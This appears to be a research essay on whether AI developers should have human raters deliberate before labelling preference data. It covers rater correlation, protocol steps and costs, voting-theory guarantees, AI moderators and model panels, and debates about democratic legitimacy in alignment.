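m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five raters with r = 0.5 count as 5 / 3, or about 1.7 independent raters.

| Raters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

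The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, so when r is 0.5, even a thousand raters count as fewer than two independent ones. Several small panels are therefore better than one large one. If discussion produces a correlation of 0.5 within each panel, a single panel of 20 counts as 1.9 independent raters, while four separate panels of five count as 6.7 in total. This is consistent with Navajas and colleagues' finding that combining people across groups helps.

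Researchers can estimate the correlation that discussion adds if several panels choose between the same two answers. This correlation, r, is the amount by which the agreement rate within panels exceeds the rate across panels, divided by 1 minus the rate across panels. If members of the same panel agree 84 percent of the time and members of different panels agree 68 percent of the time, r is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. The estimate doesn't capture errors that all the panels share, such as favoring long answers. Raters who work alone also make these errors.

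On questions of value, the formula describes how well the raters represent a population rather than how close they come to a right answer. Five people who have adopted each other's views tell a developer roughly as much about public opinion as one or two would.

### When shared reasons are worth the lost independence

The formula also shows how much discussion must improve individual judgements to offset the correlation it adds, and the requirement is demanding for a short conversation. If five raters start out independent and discussion raises r to 0.5, it must cut the variance of each rater's error by more than two thirds for the group's average to improve. If r was already 0.1 before the discussion, it must cut the variance by a little more than half.

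The strongest argument for discussion is that it can correct a mistake most raters make. Suppose each rater working alone has a 40 percent chance of spotting that an answer contains a false claim. A majority of five independent raters would be right 32 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 would be right about 2 percent of the time, so adding raters makes the result worse. If one rater's explanation raises everyone's chance to 60 percent, the panel will be right about 60 percent of the time, even if its members always agree afterward.

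Discussion makes raters' judgments less independent, but this is worth accepting when one rater can point out something that most would miss, or when raters are using different criteria without realising it. It is harder to justify when most raters would get the item right alone, or on matters of taste, where the developer mainly wants to know how opinions are split.

### AI suggestions and AI moderators

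An AI system that helps raters can lead them to make the same errors, because the same system may advise every panel. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether people who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

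People who had to supply corrections made fewer of them and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was people's attitude to AI, which the researchers had surveyed at least a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors, while people who favoured automation relied too much on the suggestions.

Everyone in the experiment saw AI suggestions, so it can't show how people would have done without them. But it does show that requiring a little extra effort can stop someone from correcting an AI, even when the right figure is in front of them. Raters may have even less reason to resist a suggestion about which of two answers is better. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement can overstate label quality when several annotators have seen the same suggestion.

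An AI moderator can influence people without suggesting a label. It might misstate a rule, as the system that Khadar and colleagues tested sometimes did, or choose which critiques to reflect in a group statement, as the Habermas Machine does. If one system moderates every panel, comparing the panels won't reveal its influence. Detecting it would require randomly assigning some panels to a different AI model and others to a human moderator or to no moderator.

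Replacing human panels with groups of AI models creates a further problem. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six language models moral dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit more people. Each model rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable the harm was, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of itself. The groups had six rounds of discussion and were told to work towards a shared judgement.

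In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, such as pushing a person to their death to save five others, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable in groups than alone, though the change for GPT-4.1 was significant only in groups of three. Across the models, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as when it was caused by flipping a switch.

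Human groups also become more willing to accept such harm, apparently because discussion makes them more sensitive to consequences. The models' shift seemed to have other causes, which varied. Some models gave less weight to moral rules, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. Every group consisted of copies of one model, so the shift can't have come from members with different values or knowledge informing each other. Some of it may have come from the extra rounds of reasoning or the instruction to agree.

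These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a developer who replaces one AI judge with a panel to reduce noise could also change the moral judgements in the training data. The developer could check for this beforehand by giving the same dilemmas to single models and to groups.

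## How would a deliberative rating protocol run, and what would it cost?

In a workable protocol, raters would judge every pair of answers independently, discuss only the pairs they disagree on, and then judge those pairs independently again. In an illustrative budget for 1,000 pairs, this takes twice as many hours as having the same five raters work without discussion. A developer could hire ten independent raters per pair for the same money, so discussion is worth the cost only if it provides something that five more independent ratings wouldn't.

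### From first vote to second panel

Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on preference data. The reasons for each step come from separate experiments and from research on grant review, where scientists score proposals alone, discuss them as a panel, and then score them again.

Each rater first judges every pair of answers privately, recording which is better and by how much, or "no preference". Without this first vote, a developer can't tell whether the discussion changed anything. Voting first also gives raters a view of their own before they hear anyone else's. On grant panels at the US National Institutes of Health, a few assigned reviewers announce their scores first. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) reports that the other members anchor their own scores to those.

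The developer then picks the pairs to discuss, mostly ones that split the raters. Discussing every pair would probably be wasteful. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10 to 13 percent of proposals across the funding line. The developer should still add a random sample of unanimous pairs, because raters who agree may all have made the same mistake.

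Groups should be small and include people from both sides of the first vote. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) cites research suggesting that conformity begins in groups of about five and that conversation gets worse in groups larger than eight. In an experiment with three-person groups, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that discussion was worse when nobody held an opposing view. Reshuffling the groups between sessions would make it harder for any group to develop its own standard.

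Before anyone speaks, each rater writes down a reason, and the group sees all the reasons at once so that the first speaker can't frame the question for everyone else. Members then speak for equal lengths of time in random order, which lets the developer measure any advantage the first speaker still has. Afterwards each rater votes again in private, with no bonus for agreeing.

The developer should store both votes, the reasons, the speaking order, and codes identifying each rater and group. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show why the codes matter in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They ran simulations with real ratings, including a set of online comments that the same people had labelled in batches. When they ignored who had rated what, 500 ratings seemed enough to tell a good model from a worse one by accuracy, but when they accounted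 for the batches, they needed 2,500. Discussion links raters' judgements even more closely, so a developer who ignores the groups would also be overconfident in the results.

The last step is to give a sample of the discussed pairs to a second group of new raters. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, give the clearest reason for the expense. Agreement beyond chance among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, so anyone who saw only one panel would have thought the discussion had worked very well.

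*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* describes earlier studies with a similar result, in which panel discussion reduced disagreement among reviewers without making the final score more reliable. Using two panels may help. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports a randomised trial by Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, in which funding decisions were more reliable with two independent panels than with one. Some of that gain may come from averaging more people's scores.

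### Which pairs are really contested?

When five raters judge each pair, careless mistakes alone could produce many three-to-two splits. If all five had the same tastes and each picked the answer they liked better 80 percent of the time, 26 percent of pairs would split this way. A developer who sends every such pair to discussion could therefore spend the whole discussion budget on pairs that nobody really disagrees about.

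Before any discussion, the raters could judge the split pairs again, alone, as an inexpensive safeguard against discussing pairs that split by chance. With five raters and two minutes per judgement, 200 pairs would take 33 rater-hours. If all the splits were due to chance, only about 51 of the pairs would split three to two again, and dropping the rest would save 124 rater-hours of discussion at ten minutes per pair. Raters with firm, opposing views would mostly split the same way twice. The second vote also shows how often raters change their minds without discussion.

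Disagreement between AI models can also help find difficult items. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' labels with experts' labels for 825 tutor remarks from online tutoring transcripts. Each remark needed one of 30 labels, and the models' combined accuracy fell as their disagreement rose. The models have to be different, because asking one model to imitate several experts produced little variation, while models from different companies varied much more.

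In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) used the same idea to choose between two filters for a workplace chatbot. The filters gave different results on 1,011 of 7,795 questions, and the researchers asked people to judge 50 of those. People often disagreed on them too, with an agreement score of only 0.21 after correction for chance. But the researchers didn't ask about questions on which the filters agreed, so we can't tell whether people would have agreed more on those.

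Model disagreement will also miss some disputes. If every model rates long answers higher, their ratings will match on a pair that divides people who care about length. So it seems safer to use model disagreement to add pairs to the list than to remove pairs that people have split on.

### A budget for 1,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of answers and five raters for each pair. A solo judgement takes two minutes, and a discussion, including the final vote, takes each rater ten minutes. One pair in five is contested. These numbers are illustrative, and the comparison between plans is easy to redo with different ones.

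The table uses pay rates of $28 and $90 an hour, the lowest and highest for annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The last column shows how many independent raters could judge each pair with the same hours of rater time.

| Plan | Hours | Cost at $28 an hour | Cost at $90 an hour | Independent raters for the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five raters alone | 167 | $4,700 | $15,000 | 5 |
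| The same, plus discussion of the contested fifth | 333 | $9,300 | $30,000 | 10 |
| The same, plus discussion of every pair | 1,000 | $28,000 | $90,000 | 30 |

The fair comparison for the middle plan is therefore ten independent raters per pair. Comparing its five deliberating raters to only five independent ones would credit discussion with improvements that the extra money could have bought by adding more raters.

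Ten independent raters would be a serious alternative to deliberation. Pandita and colleagues note that three to five raters is usual and urge people who build evaluation datasets to consider more. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, an analysis of grant reviews from four funders, estimates that a proposal would need between 8 and 15 independent reviewers for its average score to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good". Using that many reviewers is impractical when each has to read a whole proposal, but much easier when each judgement takes two minutes.

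The best balance between more raters per item and more items depends on what the developer wants to know. In Pandita and colleagues' results for the online comments, the cheapest adequate design for matching the most common label used one rating per comment and spent the rest of the budget on more comments. For matching the full spread of opinion, the best number was between 4 and 40 ratings per comment, depending on the measure.

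A developer could also spend the extra money on independent raters only for pairs where the first five split. The 167 hours needed to discuss 200 contested pairs would be enough for 25 more raters to judge each of those pairs, for a total of 30. If 60 percent of the rater population prefers answer A, a majority of five favours A 68 percent of the time, a majority of ten 73 percent, and a majority of 30 about 86 percent (breaking ties with a coin toss). This seems a stronger alternative to discussion than having ten raters judge every pair. Adding raters doesn't help when most of them overlook the same error.

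Two minutes may be too long for a solo judgement. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 items for harmlessness and 100 for helpfulness, and took a little under a minute per item on average, not counting long pauses. At one minute each, five raters working alone would need 83 hours, and discussing the contested fifth would bring the total to 250. The fair comparison would then be with 15 independent raters per pair, who would take the same total time, so discussion looks like a less efficient use of time the faster people can judge alone.

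Ten minutes may also be too short for a discussion, since it leaves each of five people less than two minutes to speak. Khadar and colleagues report that participants in the 2018 crowdsourcing study by Schaekermann and colleagues spent up to four hours labelling and discussing ten items, or 24 minutes per item. At that rate, discussing 200 pairs would take 400 rater-hours instead of 167, and the plan would cost as much as 17 independent raters per pair. But four hours was the upper end, and that study's fixed stages could leave people waiting.

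Participants also drop out of live groups. Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 participants, but only 1,173 finished the study in a complete group of three, so about a fifth of recruits produced no usable discussion. Larger groups are more likely to lose a member. If each person has a 5 percent chance of leaving during a session, 14 percent of groups of three will lose someone, compared with 23 percent of groups of five.

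The checks also add to the cost. Having a second group of five raters judge 40 of the contested pairs individually and then discuss them adds 40 hours. Having the original raters discuss 50 unanimous pairs adds another 42. With both checks, the middle plan takes about 415 hours, not including paid scheduling or moderation.

### Discussing the criteria once

Discussing criteria takes less rater time than discussing items once a project is large enough. Suppose 20 raters share the 1,000 pairs, and each spends three hours discussing what makes an answer good before they start. That adds 60 hours, regardless of the number of pairs. Discussing every contested pair adds 167 hours per 1,000 pairs, so the two plans add the same amount of time at 360 pairs. With 10,000 pairs, discussing items would add 1,667 hours, while discussing criteria would still add 60 unless raters needed a refresher.

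*Activating the Annotator* (2026) measured a fixed amount of added time of this kind, although its participants reflected on their own experience instead of talking to each other. The exercise raised the median time spent on things other than labelling from 7.9 to 18.6 minutes. Labelling was no slower and perhaps slightly faster, and by the paper's projection, faster labelling would make up for the added time after about 48 items. That projection relies on a difference in speed that could easily be due to chance, and it doesn't account for fatigue.

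Annotators seem to learn about each other's standards by discussing them. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), people labelling anti-autistic language came to understand how their colleagues approached the task. Some, for instance, had been judging each sentence by its likely impact on an autistic person. The group also proposed a simpler set of labels. These findings don't address whether the annotators' labels improved.

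He and colleagues provide better evidence that a few hours spent on criteria can improve labels. Two education experts had written a guide to the tutoring labels and revised it over six months. Six AI models matched the experts' labels 53.4 percent of the time when they followed the first version and 57.8 percent when they followed the final one. The researchers then returned to the first version and tried three ways of improving it with a little of the experts' time.

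| What the experts did | Time per expert | Accuracy with the revised guide |
|---|---|---|
| Edited revisions that a model had proposed | 0.9 hours | 53.7% at best |
| Answered a model's questions about the rules | 3.0 hours | 60.5% at best |
| Labelled disputed remarks and explained why | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |

A model turned the experts' explanations into the new guide. Both experts had already done the six months of work when they gave these explanations, so the result doesn't show that three hours can replace six months. The test labels were also their own, and the readers of the guide were AI models, which may need different instructions from people. Still, in the comparison of the three methods, the experts seem to have conveyed their standards better by explaining decisions on difficult cases than by editing rules in the abstract. A criteria session for raters could take the same approach,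 starting from about 20 contested pairs.

A group can also agree on criteria that don't measure what it meant to measure. Kraus and Kroll recount a project that tried to sort television programmes by violence. The researchers focused so much on agreement that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama. Raters might likewise agree that an answer is "safe" if it contains a warning, and then consistently reward useless warnings.

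Several groups should therefore write criteria separately, starting from the same contested pairs. If they write similar rules, the remaining raters can apply those rules working alone, and the developer can reserve group discussion for pairs the rules don't settle.

### What voting theory guarantees

Discussion can improve a group's choice even if nobody changes their mind, as long as it reveals how strongly people feel. Researchers study this idea with a measure called metric distortion. They represent people and answers as points in a space, where people prefer answers closer to them. The best answer is the one with the smallest total distance to everyone. A voting rule uses only people's rankings, so it may choose an answer with a larger total distance than the best one. Its distortion is the worst possible ratio between those two distances.

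Suppose answers A and B are one unit apart. Of 100 raters, 51 are almost halfway between them but slightly closer to A, and 49 are right at B. A wins the vote. Its total distance from the raters is about 51 × 0.5 + 49 × 1 = 74.5, while B's is about 51 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the majority has chosen an answer with 2.9 times the total distance. No deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a ratio below 3.

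Random groups of three now discuss A and B. In Goel and colleagues' main model, a group chooses the answer with the smaller total distance from its members. One member who strongly prefers B outweighs two who only slightly prefer A, so a group chooses A only if all three members come from the nearly indifferent 51. That happens in about 13 percent of groups, and the other 87 percent or so choose B.

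When there are more than two answers, groups discuss them two at a time, and the Copeland rule selects the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests. Goel and colleagues prove that with groups of three, the winner's cost is at most 2.78 times the lowest possible. In a second model, the group's choice is partly random, and a group is more likely to choose an answer with stronger support. Groups of four guarantee a cost ratio of at most 1.91 in this model, whereas no rule without discussion, even a randomized one, can guarantee a ratio below 2.11. In both models, the guaranteed ratio approaches 1, the lowest possible, as groups grow.

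What the groups discuss matters too. If each group could pick its favourite from a long list, it might choose an answer that suits only its own members. Goel and colleagues give an example in which this brings the ratio back to 3, however the groups' choices are combined. The problem doesn't arise in preference data if every group has to choose between the same two answers.

*Deliberation via Matching* (Munagala, Ye and Zhang, 2026) describes a protocol that needs only two-person conversations. For every two answers, the protocol matches people who disagree about which is better, and each matched pair jointly supports the answer with the smaller total distance from them. In the example above, all 49 pairs would choose B. A voting rule then combines the pairs' choices with the individual votes. This guarantees a ratio of 3, while rules that use only head-to-head votes can't guarantee better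 than 3.11 without discussion. With only two answers, the ratio falls from 3 to 2.

The improvement from 3.11 to 3 is small, but each rater would have little to do. Munagala and colleagues show that when the population is large compared with the number of answers, a random sample is enough, and almost nobody has to judge more than one pair or have more than one conversation. They mention that people already make this kind of comparison in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

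All of these guarantees assume that the outcome of a discussion depends on how strongly people feel. Real groups may follow whoever is most fluent or speaks first. Goel and colleagues also analysed models in which strength of feeling matters less, and the guarantees got worse. The results also concern choosing a single winner, not giving every answer a score for a reward model, and they don't cover discussions that correct mistakes. (Munagala and colleagues assume outright that people's preferences stay the same.)

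If discussion helps mainly by revealing how strongly raters feel, a developer could ask them directly. In the example, B would win by 147 to 51 if "much better" counted as three votes and "slightly better" as one. This doesn't solve the problem in general. Goel and colleagues note that an earlier method that let voters mark preferences as strong or weak couldn't guarantee a ratio below 3. But the question takes only seconds, so any test of discussion ought to include it for comparison.

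### Written reasons and guided reflection

Raters who deliberate in writing don't have to be available at the same time, but they lose the chance to ask what someone meant. They could write a reason for each contested pair, read the other four raters' reasons later and vote again. If this took each rater four minutes per pair, the contested fifth of pairs would take 67 hours instead of the 167 needed for live discussion. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, live chat raised accuracy about two and a half times as much as written counterarguments did, so with these assumed times the gain per hour would be about the same.

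Another option is to have raters examine their own reasoning with an AI system. Li and colleagues tested this only as preparation for a discussion. Participants spent seven minutes either talking to a chatbot that asked neutral questions about their view of a policy, answering similar questions in writing, or watching an unrelated video. They then discussed the policy in groups of three. A language model scored the discussions on criteria such as how well people justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments.

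Groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions than those that had watched the video, by 0.31 standard deviations. About 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Compared with the video, reflecting in writing made no detectable difference to the discussion and left people with slightly more extreme views. This suggests a risk in the protocol's written step, because someone who has just justified a choice alone may hold on to it more firmly.

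The study also roughly indicates how much of the discussion reflection could replace. On a seven-point scale, people's views moved by 0.42 points on average while they talked to the chatbot. Views also moved by 0.24 points during the unrelated video, so more than half of the movement with the chatbot may be ordinary inconsistency. The discussion then moved the chatbot group by another 0.55 points. By the end, all three groups had moved about equally far from where they started.

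Reflection therefore seems to bring forward some of the change that discussion would have caused, but to leave much of it to the discussion. The study didn't test whether the resulting judgements are better. Seven minutes per contested pair would also add 117 hours to the example budget. Using the chatbot once, before a session on criteria, would make more sense.

Khadar and colleagues used a chatbot instead of a discussion partner. Participants took an average of 15.4 minutes to label two items and talk about them, or 7.7 minutes per item. That isn't much less than the ten-minute discussion in the budget, so the saving comes mainly from not having to schedule groups or replace people who leave.

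### Groups of language models

Replacing the raters with AI models would save far more. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put three small models from different companies in a chat and told them to try to reach consensus on four tasks: estimating the number of disks in a jar, reviewing research papers, spotting sabotage by an AI agent and forecasting World Cup results.

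In all four tasks, the groups' answers were more accurate than the average of the same models' separate answers. Discussion reduced the error by 16 percent for the jar, and groups did better on 19 of 25 cases of sabotage and 31 of 44 football forecasts. But groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion on the two tasks where the researchers tested such groups. In three of the four tasks, the best single model also beat the mixed group, although it wasn't the same model each time and nobody could have known in advance which one to pick.

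After discussing the sabotage cases, the models also rated them again individually, and 417 of the 447 new ratings were identical to the number the group had agreed on. Three private ratings from such a group carry hardly more information than one. In a human panel, this pattern would be a worrying sign of conformity.

Each of these tasks had an outside standard: a count, an editorial decision, a known case of sabotage or a match result. For preference data on contested questions, the only standard is what people think. Three models might all rate a blunt medical answer above a gentle one, but that doesn't show what patients would choose after hearing each other's reasons. Using models from different companies gives a mix of training methods, which is a poor substitute for a mix of ages, religions or experiences of illness.

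Models could still check answers for factual errors, help find contested pairs or list the strongest considerations on each side before people vote. Raters would then spend less time on mistakes and more on what they care about. As with an AI moderator, though, a model's list could leave out the consideration that matters most to a particular group.

### When is it worth the money?

Kraus and Kroll argue that the answer depends on the kind of judgement. Some judgements concern things anyone can observe, such as an answer's word count, and disagreement about them is just error. Others follow rules that people can write down but that leave room for reasonable doubt, such as whether an answer followed the user's instructions. A third kind draws on people's own beliefs and experiences, such as whether a remark is sexist. Kraus and Kroll think expensive methods of consulting communities are most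 worthwhile for this third kind, where disagreement is information that developers should keep.

Their argument supports paying for enough of the right people, but it doesn't extend to paying for discussion. In their study, 80 people each judged ten of the 50 disputed questions, giving about 16 judgements per question. Each person received $4, so the whole set cost a few hundred dollars. The participants didn't discuss the questions, and their judgements were still enough for the researchers to choose the stricter filter.

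Discussion is probably a better use of money for the middle kind of task, where a group can work out what a rule means and pass that interpretation on to others. For questions of value, spending the same money on more independent raters from the relevant population will usually show more clearly how opinion divides.

A developer could run a pilot before committing the full budget. The original five raters would discuss a random half of 100 contested pairs, and 25 more raters would independently rate each pair in the other half. Each half would take 42 hours of rater time. If the developer knew of errors in some of the answers, the pilot would show which method caught more of them. Repeating both methods with new raters could show whether either produces the same verdicts again.

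## Does deliberation give the data more legitimacy?

Discussion can make raters' judgements better reasoned, but it doesn't by itself entitle the raters to speak for anyone else. That depends more on who the raters are, what they get to decide, and whether the developer has to act on the result. People who call deliberated data more "legitimate" may mean that the procedure treats those affected fairly, that those affected accept the results, or that the results have better reasons behind them.

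Rules can be well justified and accepted by users even if the people they affect had no part in making them. For example, a developer might write excellent rules for medical answers that users are happy with, without consulting any patients. In *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont distinguishes decisions that are good "for the people" from decisions made "by the people". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) treats acceptance as a further, separate matter. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" for people's belief in an authority, while most philosophers use it for whether the authority is justified.

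### Why an exchange of reasons might confer authority

The best-known case for deliberation comes from Joshua Cohen, whose definition Peter quotes in *Deliberative Democracy*. In Cohen's ideal, people justify the terms they live under "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". With a vote alone, the losing side learns only that it was outnumbered, but after a discussion it has also heard the majority's reasons and made the majority answer its own, and it may still win the argument later.

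Jürgen Habermas gives agreement an even larger role, holding that agreement reached through discourse is part of what makes a moral claim right. Lafont (2020), who describes their long dispute in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, thinks agreement is only a sign that the claim is right. Neither position gives much authority to five raters who talk for ten minutes, because both require a debate that includes the views of everyone affected.

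Joseph Raz offers a different justification for authority, one that doesn't require discussion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, he thinks an authority is justified if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A panel that catches dangerous errors in medical answers could pass this test whether or not its members reasoned as equals. The test is much harder to apply to a panel that decides how blunt a chatbot should be.

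Cohen's ideal also depends on how power is distributed. Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) argues that people won't accept the discipline of reasoning together if they can avoid the result. For example, a firm that can cheaply move its investment has little reason to deliberate seriously with workers about labour standards. A developer who can discard a panel's judgements is in much the same position, so the raters are not the developer's equals even if they are equal to one another.

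### Lafont's objection

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, opposes giving binding power to mini-publics, small groups of randomly chosen citizens who deliberate about an issue. Supporters of mini-publics claim that deliberation *filters* out uninformed opinion and that random selection makes the group a *mirror* of the population. Lafont argues that neither claim can justify binding power, and that the first undermines the second.

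If the group should decide because its judgements are better, it is unclear why its members should resemble the population. Experts might do better still, and so might a group that included well-informed foreigners or left out anyone likely to be biased. If the group should decide because it resembles the population, deliberation weakens that justification, because it is meant to change members' views, and afterwards they no longer think like the people they were chosen to resemble.

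A representative group also resembles the public only on average. On a contested issue, it will split roughly as the public would after deliberating, so its majority can't resemble everyone. Lafont points out that someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty can't also trust a body that recommends the opposite. People who haven't taken part don't know whether the group's majority shares their values, and she describes accepting its verdict anyway as blind deference.

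Preference data fit this description closely, since users don't ratify the raters' choices and usually never see them. But the objection also applies to independent labelling, where everyone else must still defer to the raters. The one advantage of independent raters is that votes from a representative sample of them show what the public thinks now, while votes taken after a discussion show what the public might think under conditions most people will never experience.

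### When deferring isn't blind

In her 2020 reply to critics, Lafont discusses two cases from the political theorist Robert Goodin. In the first, a citizen follows the majority because of a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person their way most often. Lafont agrees that this isn't blind, because the citizen has a reason to expect decisions that match their own values. In the second, the citizen follows the majority because it is most likely to be correct. Lafont calls this blind, since a correct decision might conflict with everything the citizen believes.

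Lafont's distinction leaves a good deal of room for panels that check chatbots' facts. Almost nobody wants a wrong drug dosage, so users have good reason to expect that a careful panel would decide as they would if they knew more. She accepts this kind of deference even from people who know nothing about the subject. Her objection is strongest on questions such as whether a chatbot should volunteer moral advice, where users who know the panel was careful still can't infer which side it took.

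She also worries that deference can exaggerate support. If a proposal has 65 percent support and uncommitted citizens back it only because a mini-public did, it might get 80 percent of the vote and look far less contested than it is. Training a language model can also exaggerate support, even when no one defers. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the developer sets how strongly the scores change the model's behaviour. If 65 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, their Bradley-Terry scores differ by 0.62. With a strength of 5, a model that gave the two answers equally often before training would give A about 96 percent of the time afterwards.

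Lafont still thinks mini-publics are valuable when their conclusions differ from majority opinion, because a minority can then point to evidence that people adopted its view once they were informed. In her view, the public should treat such a result as a reason to reopen the debate rather than a final decision. A developer could use deliberating raters in this way by publishing the cases where the raters' final judgements conflict with the model's current behaviour, then either changing the behaviour or explaining why not.

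### Does a chatbot's training coerce anyone?

Laws bind even people who disagree with them, so political philosophers set high standards for the procedures that produce laws. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether the same standards apply to AI. They argue that because reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can prove who is right, developers can't justify a model's rules by showing that they are correct. Democratic approaches try instead to justify the rules by giving the people affected a say.

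To show that this is better than leaving the rules to experts, Steingrüber and Baum argue, someone would have to establish four things:

1. A model's rules can coerce its users.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. Experts could not prevent it in some other way.

They find problems with all four. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat. If the user can easily shop without it or switch to another assistant, the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket. It becomes coercive if that assistant is the standard way to shop. Competition between differently trained models might therefore protect users without any vote or discussion, but it wouldn't help if every developer trained its models on similar judgements.

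The third claim raises a problem for anyone who designs a deliberative protocol. Rules such as equal speaking time already reflect values that some people reject, and designers can't use the procedure to justify those rules. People who disagree deeply may also agree only on principles such as "Be respectful," which are too vague to guide a model.

Steingrüber and Baum also point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a technique for putting values into a model, not a democratic procedure for choosing them. A developer can use it with judgements from the public or from a handful of philosophers. They suggest that a mixture of public input and expert judgement may work best. In one of their examples, which suits discussion well, members of the public say which reasons matter in a situation, and experts add any they missed.

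### The position of paid raters

Paid raters have much less control than participants in a Deliberative Poll. In *What Would Dahl Say?*, O'Flynn and Sood assess mini-publics by the political scientist Robert Dahl's five criteria for democratic procedures. The middle column of the table summarises their findings on Deliberative Polls, and the last column applies the same criteria to an ordinary labelling job.

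| Criterion | Deliberative Polls | Paid raters |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected is included | Random invitations, but about 75 percent of those invited don't attend | Whoever takes the job and passes screening |
| Members can take part equally | Moderators help, but many people hardly speak | Raters judge alone, with no one to address |
| Members can become informed | Balanced briefings and experts | The developer's guidelines |
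| Votes count equally | Confidential questionnaires | Raters who label more usually count for more |
| Members control the agenda | Weak, because sponsors choose the topic | None |

A deliberative protocol would improve the second row, and might improve the third if raters heard from people outside the company. It wouldn't improve the first or the last. O'Flynn and Sood show how much the last can matter with the example of a citizens' assembly in British Columbia, which could recommend a new voting system but couldn't change the number of seats in the legislature. That limit ruled out systems that some participants might have preferred. Raters who must choose between two answers are more constrained, since the best answer may be one that nobody showed them.

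The company's control over raters weakens their position more than payment does. The company writes the instructions, can stop hiring people who dispute them, and alone decides what to do with the results. OpenAI's practice of marking down applicants who disagreed with its researchers is an example. Paying participants can also reduce imbalances in who turns up, as O'Flynn and Sood note, and those imbalances can be large. In a Greek poll, the share of women was 23 percent lower among participants than in the sample the organisers had recruited from.

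A developer could give paid raters more standing. It could let them add prompts, reject both answers, or challenge a guideline and receive a written reply. It could also tell them beforehand what the data will train. These changes wouldn't make raters representatives of the public, but their discussions could then change the prompts and guidelines as well as the labels.

### Who is asked and how they are asked

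A developer can change who is in a rater pool without adding any discussion. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, did this with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers. They used a lottery to draw a panel of 145 from 1,394 raters, requiring the panel to match the US adult population in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. They then trained copies of a small Llama model on different sets of raters' preferences, with no discussion among the panel members at any point.

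To measure success, they used 75 principles that a sample of the US public had produced for Collective Constitutional AI. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times by how well they followed the principle. The model trained on the panel's preferences beat the model trained on the whole pool in 61.8 percent of comparisons.

Sana and colleagues also trained a model on all the raters, weighted by each person's chance of being drawn for a panel. It beat the unweighted model only 52.0 percent of the time. They prove that this weighting gives the same training objective as the average over all possible panels, so one might expect a typical panel to do about as well as the weighted model. They drew only one panel, and its much larger lead may be partly due to who happened to be on it.

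Other differences between the models make the result harder to interpret. Each panel member counted equally, while in the whole pool people who made more comparisons had more influence. The panel supplied 5,737 comparisons, against 57,750 for the whole pool, and all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model trained on each comparison about ten times as often. When the researchers shortened its training to allow for this, the order of the models didn't change. Comparing the panel with several others of 145 people drawn without quotas would show more directly whether matching the population was what helped.

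According to the abstract, the panel came first under six methods of combining the rankings, though the detailed results name only five. The number of methods matters less than it seems to, because they all summarise the same 15,000 rankings by one AI judge. The panel also matched the US less closely than it appeared to, since only 56 of its 145 members were in the country.

Despite these doubts, the study shows that choosing different raters can change a model without any deliberation. It measures how well the model fits one public's stated principles, which is closer to fairness towards that public than to correctness. A full test would have a convenience sample and a representative panel each judge the same answers, both alone and after discussion. If most of the gain came from changing who the raters are, a developer who cares about representation should spend money on recruitment first.

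### Should disagreement survive for its own sake?

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, object to the very aim of reducing disagreement. They want developers to preserve differences between annotators for their own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself), and not just treat them as noise or useful information, because these differences embody the variety of human values. They note that most large public preference datasets have either one annotator per item or a single combined label.

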